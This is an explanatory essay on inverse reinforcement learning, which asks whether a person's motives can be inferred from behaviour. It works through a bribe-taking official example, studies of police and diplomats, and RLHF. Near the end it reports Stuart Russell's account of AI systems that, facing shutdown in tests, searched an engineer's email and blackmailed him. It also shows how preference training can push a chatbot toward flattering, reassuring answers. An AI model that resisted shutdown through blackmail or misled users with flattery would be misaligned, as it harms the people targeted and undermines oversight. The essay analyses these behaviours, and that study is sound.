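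This result is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses almost nothing if a machine picks the wrong option for him. The scale from 0 to 1 doesn't reflect this because it compares only the rankings, not how much is at stake.

The 2024 paper also shows that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves like someone who follows the observer's model perfectly but has a slightly distorted version of the real reward function. An official who follows the Boltzmann formula but exaggerates his distaste for bribes by a tenth meets this condition.

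### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first show, however, that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible when the person can choose from a continuous range of actions.

In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter is near 1 if the person likes high numbers and near 0 if they like low ones. The observer sees the person pick 1 once and infers that they like high numbers. But people who like low numbers might also wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is tiny, they would still behave almost exactly as the model predicts, but the observer would have inferred the opposite of what they like.

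Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

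The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's real choices $\pi^*$ and is 0 when it predicts them perfectly. The divergence is averaged only over situations the person gets into, so it doesn't matter if the model is wrong about others.

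The number $c$ comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition requires each action to fit one level of the want best and to fit other levels worse the further they are from that one. The larger $c$ is, the faster the fit worsens.

The official meets the condition if the only unknown is the net value of the bribe. Suppose the observer considers values between $-3$ and 3, and assumes that $\beta$ is 1.1 when it is really 1. The divergence is about 0.001 and $c$ is about 0.04, so the theorem limits the typical error to about 0.22. The actual error is about 0.09, since the observer infers a value of 0.91 instead of 1. Because the theorem limits the squared error, a divergence a hundred times smaller makes the limit on the error itself only ten times smaller.

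Hong and colleagues also give limits for two particular mistakes, false beliefs about how the world responds and short-sightedness. In both cases, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. For false beliefs the limit is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta_P$ is the size of the error in the transition probabilities. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, mistaking a 10% risk for an 11% risk gives a limit of 8. An observer who predicted that the official takes 26.9% of bribes, when he takes 73.1%, would have a divergence of only 0.46. The limit is correct but says nothing useful about him.

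Log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid on which going up is best when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. The official's choices could follow the same pattern. Perhaps he takes bribes to pay for drink if he cares little about his children, refuses them if he cares somewhat more because he won't risk the job that feeds his family, and takes them to pay for school if he cares desperately. A bribe would then be consistent with his caring very little or a great deal, and a small error in the model could switch the observer from one explanation to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its conditions don't hold could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

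### Why both results are true

The two groups prove different things. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, which excludes the ambiguity that remains even when the model is correct. They consider that ambiguity a separate issue from errors in the model. Skalse and Abate allow for it, and their worst cases about risk and time come from it. In the inspection example, the observer who considers only fear has one unknown and a unique answer, so Hong and colleagues' theorem applies. With separate unknowns for meeting an inspector and not meeting one, infinitely many answers fit the record, and a change of one percentage point can make them differ widely.

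The guarantees also differ. Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if the observer could confuse even one pair of reward functions, however unlikely that pair is. Hong and colleagues average over the records that the person might produce.

The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the reward parameters, which makes the officials at $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ almost identical. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny when two people want opposite things and huge when their rewards differ only in scale. They also call log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do not guarantee how well a machine would perform in a new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

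So an observer can tolerate small errors in the model if there are good reasons to rule out the strange reward functions. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. For example, if the official cares about only one event, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best. But the restricted set must still include the true reward function. An official who wants the school paid, fears prison and dislikes taking bribes cares about three things, so the single-event restriction would exclude that official's true reward function.

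### Experiments with simulated mistakes

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports an experiment on how much specific biases affect the inference. It used 20 randomly generated worlds, with 10 states and 2 actions each, and 64 possible reward functions. Each simulated person had one of eight biases, and each bias was tested at several strengths. For example, some people overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and others looked only a few steps ahead. An observer who knew the bias and its strength watched up to 30 steps and computed the probability of each reward function.

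For seven of the eight biases, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one when the bias was at its most favourable strength. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Strong optimism gave the best results. But at many other strengths, the biases made the inference worse.

A short-sighted person can be informative because different wants lead to different behaviour sooner. In the paper's driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side.

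The official could reveal his motive in the same way. Suppose the school sends one large bill a year, and every 200 towards it is worth 2 units to a father who wants it paid. A far-sighted father takes 73.1% of the bribes all year round, as does a man who loves cash. A short-sighted father thinks about the school only in the month of the bill, so he takes 26.9% of the bribes in the other eleven months. His choices in those months are as informative as the waiver was to an observer who knows he is short-sighted.

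An observer who thinks the person is far-sighted will go badly wrong. The person takes about 31% of the bribes over the year, so the observer infers that a bribe is worth $-0.81$ to him and that the money benefits him by only 0.19. A machine acting on this inference would value the scholarship at $-0.31$ and would not apply for it.

The simulations in *Human irrationality* show the same danger. Treating a biased person as someone who makes only random mistakes could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and relying on the prior. An observer who assumed the right type of bias, but only roughly the right strength, still did better than one who assumed random mistakes. This is encouraging because psychologists are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than exactly how short-sighted a particular official is.

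Hong and colleagues tested their theorem on three small grids. The simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping in a different direction. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others undervalued the future. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose with the divergence between the model and the person, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never led to large errors. The observer had to infer only one number, and the theorem is most likely to hold in problems of that kind.

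### Learning the bias, or assuming that the person teaches

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. An observer of the official would need some months in which his goal was already known, or a reason to think he is usually sensible.

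Another error is to assume that a person is teaching when they are not, which Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan have studied. The block-building game from the discussion of assistance games shows what it can cost. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the person wants both of the last two blocks at the side. Someone who wants one at the side and one on top, and isn't trying to signal, starts with either block equally often. The table shows how often the pair builds the wrong shape:

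| | The person signals | The person does not signal |
|---|---|---|
| The robot expects signals | 0% | 37.5% |
| The robot does not expect signals | 25% | 25% |

Expecting signals helps the machine only if the person gives them at least a third of the time. An official who leaves the school bill on his desk may be signalling to the machine, or he may not mean anything by it.

### People who are still finding out what they want

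All these models treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. But a new official may not know how he will feel about taking bribes until he has taken a few. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning his own preferences and sees his actions but not the rewards. They consider two kinds of learner.

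The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per decision, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can find out what this learner likes best simply by assuming it is whatever they did last. The total loss from doing this is at most slightly more than the learner's own. But this is close to copying, and the observer learns nothing about motives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the rest of the learner's preferences. Someone who always chooses the same action may care about nothing else, or may like all the actions equally.

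The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula, but with reward estimates that improve over time. The observer can calculate the rewards from how often each action appears in the whole record. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the learner to have tried every action at least once, and the guarantee is weak when some actions are rare.

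It may also take a very long time. Suppose a bribe is really worth 1 to the new official, but he expects to hate it. After $t$ months he values it at $1-2/\sqrt{t}$, so he starts at $-1$, reaches 0 in the fourth month and 0.8 after about eight years. An observer who averages over the whole record will typically estimate the value at 0.07 after one year and 0.65 after ten. Getting within 0.1 of the truth takes about 1,600 months, which is longer than any official's career. Giving recent months more weight would reduce this delay but make the estimate noisier.

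The paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is purely theoretical. They assume that the observer knows $\beta$, that rewards involve no chance and that the learner doesn't discount the future. The learner's estimates must also approach the exact truth, which they concede is unrealistic for people with limited mental powers. For the Boltzmann learner, they conjecture but don't prove that an observer can predict the choices the learner will eventually settle on.

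### How little of this comes from people

Skalse and Abate's two papers also contain no experiments. *Human irrationality* explains that its experiments simulate people because researchers cannot give a volunteer exactly one bias or look up what the volunteer really wants. If they ask the volunteer, they need a theory of how people report their wants, and an error in that theory would spoil the test without anyone noticing.

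Hong and colleagues did run one test with people, in which ten players tried Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled play would infer the wrong position. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate all ten players together, then changed the observer's model in steps from a nearly perfect player to this program. The inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sudden failures.

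This is evidence that human mistakes need not resemble the worst cases in the theorems, but the test was very small. The observer again had one number to infer, the "human" was a program that blended ten players, and the last model in the series was correct by construction. The players seem to have been colleagues, since the paper thanks members of two Berkeley research groups for the demonstrations.

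A better test would need people with known goals, several possible motives and models that are wrong in realistic ways. Researchers could reward some volunteers for the cash they held and others only when a school fund reached its target, and let them accept or refuse bribes in a game with inspections. They could then infer each volunteer's goal, first with the best available model and then with one slightly wrong about the risk of inspection. If the inferred goals became gradually less accurate, Hong and colleagues' optimism would have much better support. If a small change in the model often led researchers to infer that a volunteer saving for the school wanted cash, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem. The volunteers would be pursuing these goals for only an afternoon, though, and might make different mistakes about something they had cared about for years.

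## Can changed incentives separate need from greed?

An observer who watched the official take bribes for a thousand months learned nothing about his motive, but was almost certain of it after the school waived the fee and the official refused five bribes. The waiver changed what a bribe could do for him without changing what he wanted. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have worked out how many such changes an observer needs. Governments have also changed the incentives of real officials, sometimes with unwanted results.

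### An observer who can redesign the world

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the most powerful observer possible, who decides what every action leads to, watches what the person does, then changes what the actions lead to and watches again. They assume the person always acts optimally and cares only about which state he is in.

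The observer first finds the best and worst states by making the person choose between pairs of states, keeping the winners of each round to find the best and the losers to find the worst. The observer then measures where each remaining state falls between these two by letting the person either stay in it for certain or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst.

Suppose the official's best state is a month with the fee paid and no bribe (worth 2), and his worst is a month in which he took a bribe and gained nothing from it (worth $-1$). An ordinary month is worth 0. He prefers a gamble between the best and worst states to an ordinary month whenever the chance of the best state is above one third, so on a scale from 0 to 1 an ordinary month is worth 1/3. The observer finds this figure by changing the odds. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices are enough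 to get within 0.001. The observer can test all the states at the same time, so even a problem with many states needs few experiments.

Even unlimited experiments cannot determine the scale and zero point of the rewards, which Amin and Singh reasonably regard as a matter of units. The experiments also cannot rule out that the person wants nothing.

Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who could only build walls in a maze. The maze had 100 squares, of which one was worth 10 to the simulated person, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the largest error in the value of any square:

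| How the observer chose the mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best result from 100 mazes and ten settings | More than 5 |
| 25 mazes, chosen at random | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible | 0.27 |

Choosing environments well therefore greatly reduces how much behaviour we need to observe. In one of their illustrations, a person always takes the shortest path to square $x$, and some of these paths pass through square $y$. He may like $y$ as well, or it may just be on the way. When a wall makes $x$ eleven steps away but leaves $y$ four steps away, he goes to $y$, which shows that he likes it too.

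*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea with methods that choose each new environment based on the expert's behaviour in earlier ones. Villin and colleagues add a guarantee for an observer with a fixed list of environments. The observer tries each one in turn until the estimate is reliable, then always picks the one it can still learn the most from. The loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and in their experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. They assume that the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, with a known level of randomness. If the expert is not, an extra error remains in proportion to the shortfall.

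### When two sets of conditions are enough

Most observers cannot redesign anything, but they may see the same person under two sets of rules. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that this is often sufficient. They study someone who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known amount of randomness $\lambda$ (which is $1/\beta$). For any policy $\pi$, every reward function that explains it has the form

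$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v(s)$ can be any number at all for each state. The policy fixes the first term, and the observer knows nothing about $v$, which stands for how good it is to be in each state. A second set of conditions gives a second expression of the same kind, with its own $v$. Since the person's wants are the same in both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. If the conditions differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant.

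The conditions can differ in what actions lead to, or only in the discount factor. In the earlier two-state example, the official either mildly prefers taking bribes or suffers from each one and is compensated a month later. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. If the official learns that he has a 22% chance of being transferred each month, and that nothing after a transfer counts, his effective discount factor falls to about 0.7. The first reward function still predicts a 73.1% chance that he takes a bribe, but the second predicts 26.9%, because the compensation may never come.

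Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. With $|S|$ states, $v$ has $2|S|$ unknown values, and the reward function is fixed up to a constant exactly when $2|S|-1$ of the equations are independent. The transfer example has two states and four equations, and three of the equations are independent, so the official's reward function is fixed up to a constant. The experts can be different people who want the same things, or one person whose circumstances change over time.

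Small changes help little in practice. If the official's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.89, the second reward function would predict 71.1% instead of 26.9%, and the observer would need about 2,000 months of data to tell 71.1% from 73.1% with any confidence. Cao and colleagues warn that nearly identical conditions magnify the errors that come from limited data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two environments as an angle and proves that a larger angle gives a better guarantee that the inferred reward will work in a third environment.

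### What the theorems leave open

The reward functions in these results assign values to situations and actions, so they can distinguish motives only if the observer's description of those situations and actions does. In the transfer example, the observer learns that taking a bribe is worth 1 unit more than refusing it. The observer doesn't learn whether the bribe-taker values the fee, the cash or the act of taking the bribe, because the description has no separate entries for them.

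Another difficulty is that a change in inspections can change the reward for an action even if the official's feelings stay the same. For the official who fears only the inspector, tripling the inspections triples the average penalty for taking a bribe. An observer who assumes that the reward for taking a bribe is fixed may find that no reward function fits both records. The observer can avoid this by treating "caught by an inspector" as a separate state.

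Rolland and colleagues prove that even an observer with unlimited records under unlimited conditions cannot recover the full reward function if some part of the situation changes independently of the person's actions and everything else, as the weather does. The school's decision to charge the official a fee may be like this. His choices show that he wants fewer bribes when there is no fee, but not how much better off he is in such a month. A machine would need to know that to decide whether to spend its time lobbying the school for a waiver.

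Rolland and colleagues offer two ways to handle a reward function that behaviour doesn't fully reveal. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour often doesn't need to know the reward function exactly. In their simulation of a person crossing a windy grid, observing four experts who faced different winds was enough to compute the best route under any new pattern of wind, although the reward function remained ambiguous. The observer can also assume that the reward depends on a short list of known features. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, two sets of conditions left the reward function ambiguous, but assuming that it was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities determined it exactly.

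The same assumption helps with the official. If the only candidates are the fee, the cash and the act, with the cost of 1 already known, the observer has three weights to find and needs three conditions in which they come apart:

| Conditions | Wants the schooling paid for | Wants cash | Enjoys the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of 500, fee due | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Wage of 1,000, fee due | 26.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
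| Wage of 500, fee due, but he has to hand over every bribe | 26.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The percentages are the share of bribes he takes at $\beta=1$. Replacing the last condition with a fee waiver would not help, because the waiver would separate the motives in the same way as the higher wage does.

### Doubling his wage

With a wage of 1,000, the official has 600 left after living costs, so he can pay the 300 fee honestly. If he only wants to pay for the schooling, the rise has the same effect on him as the waiver, and at $\beta=1$ he cuts his bribes from 73.1% to 26.9%. A perfectly rational official with this goal would stop altogether. If he wants cash or enjoys the act, his behaviour does not change under the table of payoffs.

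The rise is informative only if it lets him cover the fee. A wage of 690 would leave him 10 short, so he would need the bribe as much as before and the observer would learn nothing. A wage of 700 would be as informative as 1,000, because either would cover the fee.

The man who wants cash may take fewer bribes once he has more money, because most people care less about an extra 200 when they already have plenty. The prediction that he won't change is therefore also too simple. If he values money logarithmically, the 200 that was worth 2 units when he had 100 to spare is worth only 0.52 when he has 600. A bribe is then worth $-0.48$ to him, and he takes 38.3% of those he is offered. Five refusals would favour the schooling hypothesis over this man by a factor of only 2.3, compared with 148 for a man who values an extra 200 the same however much he has. The fee waiver is a cleaner test because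 it makes only people who were already paying the school richer.

A better-paid official also has more to lose if he is dismissed. Suppose that half of his cost of 1 unit is fear for his job, and that this half doubles when his wage does. The father then takes 18.2% of the bribes, and the other two take 62.2%. So with a realistic allowance for money or for fear, the predicted number of bribes falls or stays the same under every motive.

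### Police pay in Ghana

In 2010 Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2016) studied the effect on truck drivers in *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?*, using records of the bribes drivers paid on over 2,100 long-haul trips between Ghana and Burkina Faso. The trucks passed many checkpoints, and the records covered over 45,000 occasions on which an official could have asked for a bribe.

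Bribes might have changed in 2010 for other reasons, such as rising prices or heavier traffic. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the group affected by the reform with the change in an unaffected group. The comparison groups were other officials in Ghana, whose pay had not changed, and police in neighbouring countries, who had not received a raise. In an invented example, if police bribes in Ghana rose by 30% and other officials' bribes rose by 10%, the researchers would attribute the remaining 20 percentage points to the reform. This is valid only if bribes in both groups would have changed equally without the reform.

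After the salary rise, the police put more effort into collecting bribes, the bribes became larger, and drivers paid the police more in total. According to the World Bank's seminar announcement *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (2018), these increases were stable across alternative versions of the analysis.

DRG Links' *Do higher salaries reduce corruption?* reports that the share of trucks that had to pay at police checkpoints fell, but the police stopped more trucks. Suppose officers used to stop 100 trucks and take money from 60, and now stop 160 and take money from 72, or 45%. An observer who tracks the share of stopped drivers who pay would infer that the officers are becoming more honest, as the schooling hypothesis predicts, while one who counts bribes would infer the opposite. Real officers can seek out bribes, unlike the official in the example, whose envelopes arrive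 on the counter.

The total is the stronger evidence against the three hypotheses. If an official went from taking 73% of bribes to taking 88% after a pay rise, an observer restricted to those hypotheses would quickly rule out schooling and divide the probability between cash and enjoyment. But neither fits, because an official with a 73.1% chance of taking each bribe would take 88 or more out of 100 only about once in 4,000 times. The observer should conclude that the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

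That could well be pressure from above. The father whose superior dismisses anyone who stops collecting takes 88.1% of the bribes, even though he no longer needs the money. A superior who knows his officers' pay has doubled may decide their posts are worth more and demand a larger share. Relatives may ask for more help, and officers may have come to expect a better standard of living. We can't tell which explanation is right from the bribe figures alone, without knowing what the superiors took and what the families asked for.

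### Does higher pay usually help?

The Ghana result may be unusual. IGC, which supported the research, says in *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?* that the result contrasts with many cross-country and laboratory studies in which better pay went with less corruption. In *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?*, Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher used wage data from household and labour surveys and found a strong effect of this kind at relatively low incomes.

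*Money matters*, by contrast, describes low pay as a common explanation of bribery but calls the evidence surprisingly weak, since several comparisons between countries found little or no correlation. Such comparisons are hard to interpret anyway, because a government that controls corruption well may also be able to afford good pay.

Studies of particular groups of officials disagree too. *Money matters* lists two that found some effect of the expected kind. One is Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires under audits and different wages, and the other is *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption*. *Money matters* also cites the Ghanaian study as contradictory evidence.

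This disagreement makes it harder to infer officials' motives from their response to a pay rise. If the same reform reduces bribery in one office and increases it in another, the officials may want different things, or they may want the same things but work under different superiors. A government choosing a wage policy can rely on the measured effect, but a machine designed to help one official must infer the reason for it.

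### Diplomats who could park anywhere

Diplomatic immunity let diplomats at the United Nations in New York ignore parking tickets until 2002, when the city gained the right to confiscate their licence plates. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the periods before and after this change to separate the effect of the law from the effect of norms the diplomats had brought with them.

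Immunity removes the official's fear of punishment but not his distaste for taking bribes. If the 1 unit he subtracts from a bribe's value is all distaste, he still takes 73.1% of the bribes under immunity. If it is all fear, a bribe becomes worth 2 to him and he takes 88.1%. Restoring enforcement would reduce his bribe-taking only if the 1 unit is fear.

Both corruption at home and enforcement in New York seem to have affected how United Nations diplomats parked. When nobody could punish them, diplomats from more corrupt countries parked illegally more often, a correlation that NBER's *Why Some Diplomats Park Illegally* describes as strong. They were all living thousands of miles from home under the same rules, so conditions in the city cannot explain why they differed. Unpaid violations dropped sharply once the city could take their plates.

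This counts against the view that conduct is only a response to circumstances, though perhaps less than it seems to. The diplomats had immunity in New York, but their own governments could still discipline them. A diplomat whose foreign ministry would reprimand him for unpaid tickets was still under pressure to pay, and such ministries may be more common in countries with little corruption.

*Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel, 2006), an earlier version of the study, also reports that diplomats from countries where people viewed the United States less favourably committed significantly more violations. Someone listing motives for illegal parking would probably start with convenience and money, and might not think of dislike of the host country. An observer of the official could similarly have left out a motive such as resentment of the state that employs him.

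### Predicting conditions that the model has not seen

The studies of police and diplomats measure how behaviour changed without first estimating what anyone wanted. Rawat and Rust call this a reduced-form approach. It does not require assuming that people are rational, but it cannot show whether a reform left people better off by their own standards. Economists need a model of preferences, like the one in the Danish car study, to work that out.

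A model can fit the data used to build it and still be wrong, so the best check is to predict behaviour under conditions not used in the fitting. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) estimated teachers' motives from how often they came to work when attendance was monitored and tied to pay, then tested the model's predictions under different conditions. Attendance is easier to observe than bribery, because monitoring can show whether a teacher came to work, while officials can choose which bribes to hide.

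In the official's case, such a test can separate need from greed when a single reform cannot. After his wage doubles, a father takes 26.9% of the bribes and a man with a fading love of money takes 38.3%. These rates are close enough that an observer with a short record could confuse the two men, especially if the observer is unsure of $\beta$. The observer can then use a model fitted to the wage reform to predict what happens when the wage returns to 500 and the school waives the fee. The father should again take 26.9%, while the other man should go back to 73.1%, a difference of 46 percentage points.

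No such test can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's man who wants exactly the opposite of what the father wants but behaves the same way under both conditions. Observing more conditions reduces the remaining ambiguity about a person's goals if the observer's model of behaviour is right. It also gives the observer more chances to notice that the model is wrong, but not a way to find the right one.

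### What else a reform changes

Every theorem in this section assumes that the person's wants stay the same while the conditions change. Suppose the official moves his children to a better school that charges 800 after his wage doubles. He has 600 left after living costs, so he is 200 short again and takes 73.1% of the bribes, as before. He cares about their schooling as much as ever, but his standard for a decent education has risen with his income. An observer who still thinks the fee is 300 will wrongly conclude that he never cared about it.

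A reform can also change who holds the job. Suppose that six in ten officials in a passport office are fathers who only want to pay for school. Doubling wages should reduce bribery from 73.1% to 45.4%. But a well-paid post attracts people with connections, and if they push out most of the fathers, so that only two in ten officials are fathers, bribery will fall only to 63.9%. An observer who looks only at the office's average would think the raise had little effect on the original staff. Following the same officials before and after the raise avoids this error, if they stay long enough.

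Even if the staff stays the same, it is hard to infer much about any one person from an average. Suppose the share of bribes taken in an office falls from 73.1% to exactly 50% after wages double. Half the officials may be fathers who now take 26.9% of bribes, while the other half love cash and still take 73.1%. Or every official may care equally about schooling and cash, with a benefit of 1 unit from each. The raise then removes the schooling benefit, so a bribe is worth 0 to each official and each takes 50%.

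The difference matters when the machine decides whether to apply for scholarships on the officials' behalf. A scholarship is worth 1.5 to half the officials in the mixed office and $-0.5$ to the rest, while it is worth 0.5 to everyone in the uniform office, so the average is 0.5 in both. Applying for everyone would do well on average in either office, but it would make half the officials in the mixed office worse off. The machine could tell the offices apart from individual records, since officials who take at rates of 26.9% and 73.1% would be distinguishable after a year or two.

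### Experiments on people who have not agreed to them

Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who studies a mouse by rearranging its maze. Experimenting on an official is harder to justify. To find out whether he loves cash or enjoys the act, an experimenter would have to get him to take bribes and then give up the money, which means tempting him to commit a crime. Cutting his wage would test his motive as well as raising it would, but his family would go short. Other people can be harmed too, as Ghana's truck drivers were, although nobody intended it.

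Asking for his consent creates a different problem, because an official who knows that someone is testing his honesty has good reason to refuse the envelopes for a few months. Observers can instead use changes that happen anyway, such as a new salary scale or a change in the law, as the studies in Ghana and New York did. But they cannot control what else changes at the same time.

A machine that works for the official can experiment more gently by offering help, since he loses nothing by declining if he isn't interested. It could tell him about the scholarship and let him choose each month between applying, taking the bribe and doing neither. At $\beta=1$, he applies with probability 0.55 if he wants the schooling paid for and 0.14 otherwise. A single application raises the probability that he wants schooling from one third to 0.66, compared with 0.576 after a single refusal following the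 waiver.

Researchers have done little with this combination. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning emphasises teaching but considers only one environment, so the reward function remains ambiguous. The paper suggests joining the two approaches, so that a person helps the machine to understand him over a series of different tasks. For the official, these could be ordinary tasks such as paying the rent, dealing with a doctor's bill or deciding what to do with a bonus. His choices would show how he weighs his children against money without anyone having to offer him a bribe.

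## Do today's AI systems infer motives or copy conduct?

Russell's 2017 claim was about machines designed to work out what people want. Developers of today's chatbots start from something else. They first train a language model, the program behind the chatbot, on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting it to predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it. Training makes this sum as large as possible:

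$$\sum_t \log\pi(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the fragment at position $t$. This is behaviour cloning with pieces of text as the actions. If the text were a diary that the official kept while the fee was due, the best predictor would have him take the envelope in 73.1% of months, and it would need no view about why.

Predicting text well can require something close to a view of the writer's motives, though. Suppose the training text contains equal numbers of diaries by men who want the schooling paid for, men who want cash and men who enjoy the act, and that all the diaries continue after the school waives the fee. The best prediction for the first month of the waiver is a 42.3% chance of refusal. After five refusals it is 72.5%, because most diarists with that record wanted the schooling paid for. A program that predicted this accurately would track the same probabilities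 as the Bayesian observer, but it would use them to write the official's next diary entry, not to help him with the fee.

### Russell on "imitation humans"

Russell now thinks the field has built the wrong kind of machine. He said at a conference in November 2026 that around 2020 researchers stopped trying to design rational agents and began producing "imitation humans", according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The people who wrote the training data were pursuing goals such as survival, money, marriage, election victories and power, and he thinks systems trained to imitate them will probably end up with the same goals.

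In the earlier coffee example, he believes a machine trained by imitation ends up wanting the coffee for itself. In a February 2026 interview with Sinha, *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he said that AI systems are acquiring human-like objectives "not to further the objectives of human beings but for themselves".

Russell's main evidence comes from tests in which a system had reason to believe that someone might switch it off. He said that systems had searched the email of the engineer responsible, found wrongdoing, and blackmailed the engineer. Russell regards this as proof of a strong instinct for self-preservation.

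Inferring what a system wants from its conduct has the same weakness as inferring the official's motive from his bribes. A system might blackmail the engineer because it wants to go on existing, or because it can't finish its task if it is switched off. It might also be continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a cornered character resorts to blackmail. Researchers could tell the system that another program will complete the task, which would be the equivalent of waiving the school fee. If the blackmail stopped, survival was probably only a means to finishing the task. The harm to the engineer is the same under each explanation, but the remedies differ. The tests also don't show that imitation is the cause, since developers train their systems in other ways too before releasing them.

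Other researchers are less alarmed than Russell, though not always about the same thing. Russell told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe". Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) also quotes Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel and does not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". She disagreed about how soon the danger will come, and her remarks do not address the argument about imitation.

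A more direct objection is that the people in the training data want incompatible things, so a program that imitates all of them might learn many characters instead of one set of objectives. Experiments with bad training examples partly support this objection, but they aren't very reassuring, because some of the characters it could learn are unpleasant.

### What a rater's choice reveals

After the first stage of training, developers often do infer a reward function. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The usual model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

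$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward the developers want to estimate. The equation is the Boltzmann formula for a person with two actions, with $\beta$ set to 1. If raters choose one answer 73.1% of the time, its estimated reward is 1 unit higher than the other's, just as a bribe that the official takes 73.1% of the time is worth 1 unit to him.

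Developers then train the model to earn more of this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The estimated reward reflects everything that influenced raters' choices, including their ignorance. Suppose the official asks a chatbot whether he was right to take an envelope for his children's sake. One answer reassures him and the other tells him about the scholarship. Raters who know that the scholarship exists value the second answer 1 unit more. The rest suspect that the chatbot made it up, and value the reassurance 1 unit more. If 30% of raters know about the scholarship, the answer that mentions it wins 40.8% of comparisons, so its estimated reward is $\log(0.408/0.592)=-0.37$ relative to the reassurance.

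More comparisons would only make that figure more precise. Training also magnifies it. With $\lambda=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by $e^{3.74}$, or about 42. A chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would end up reassuring the official 97.7% of the time, although raters favoured reassurance in only 59.2% of their choices.

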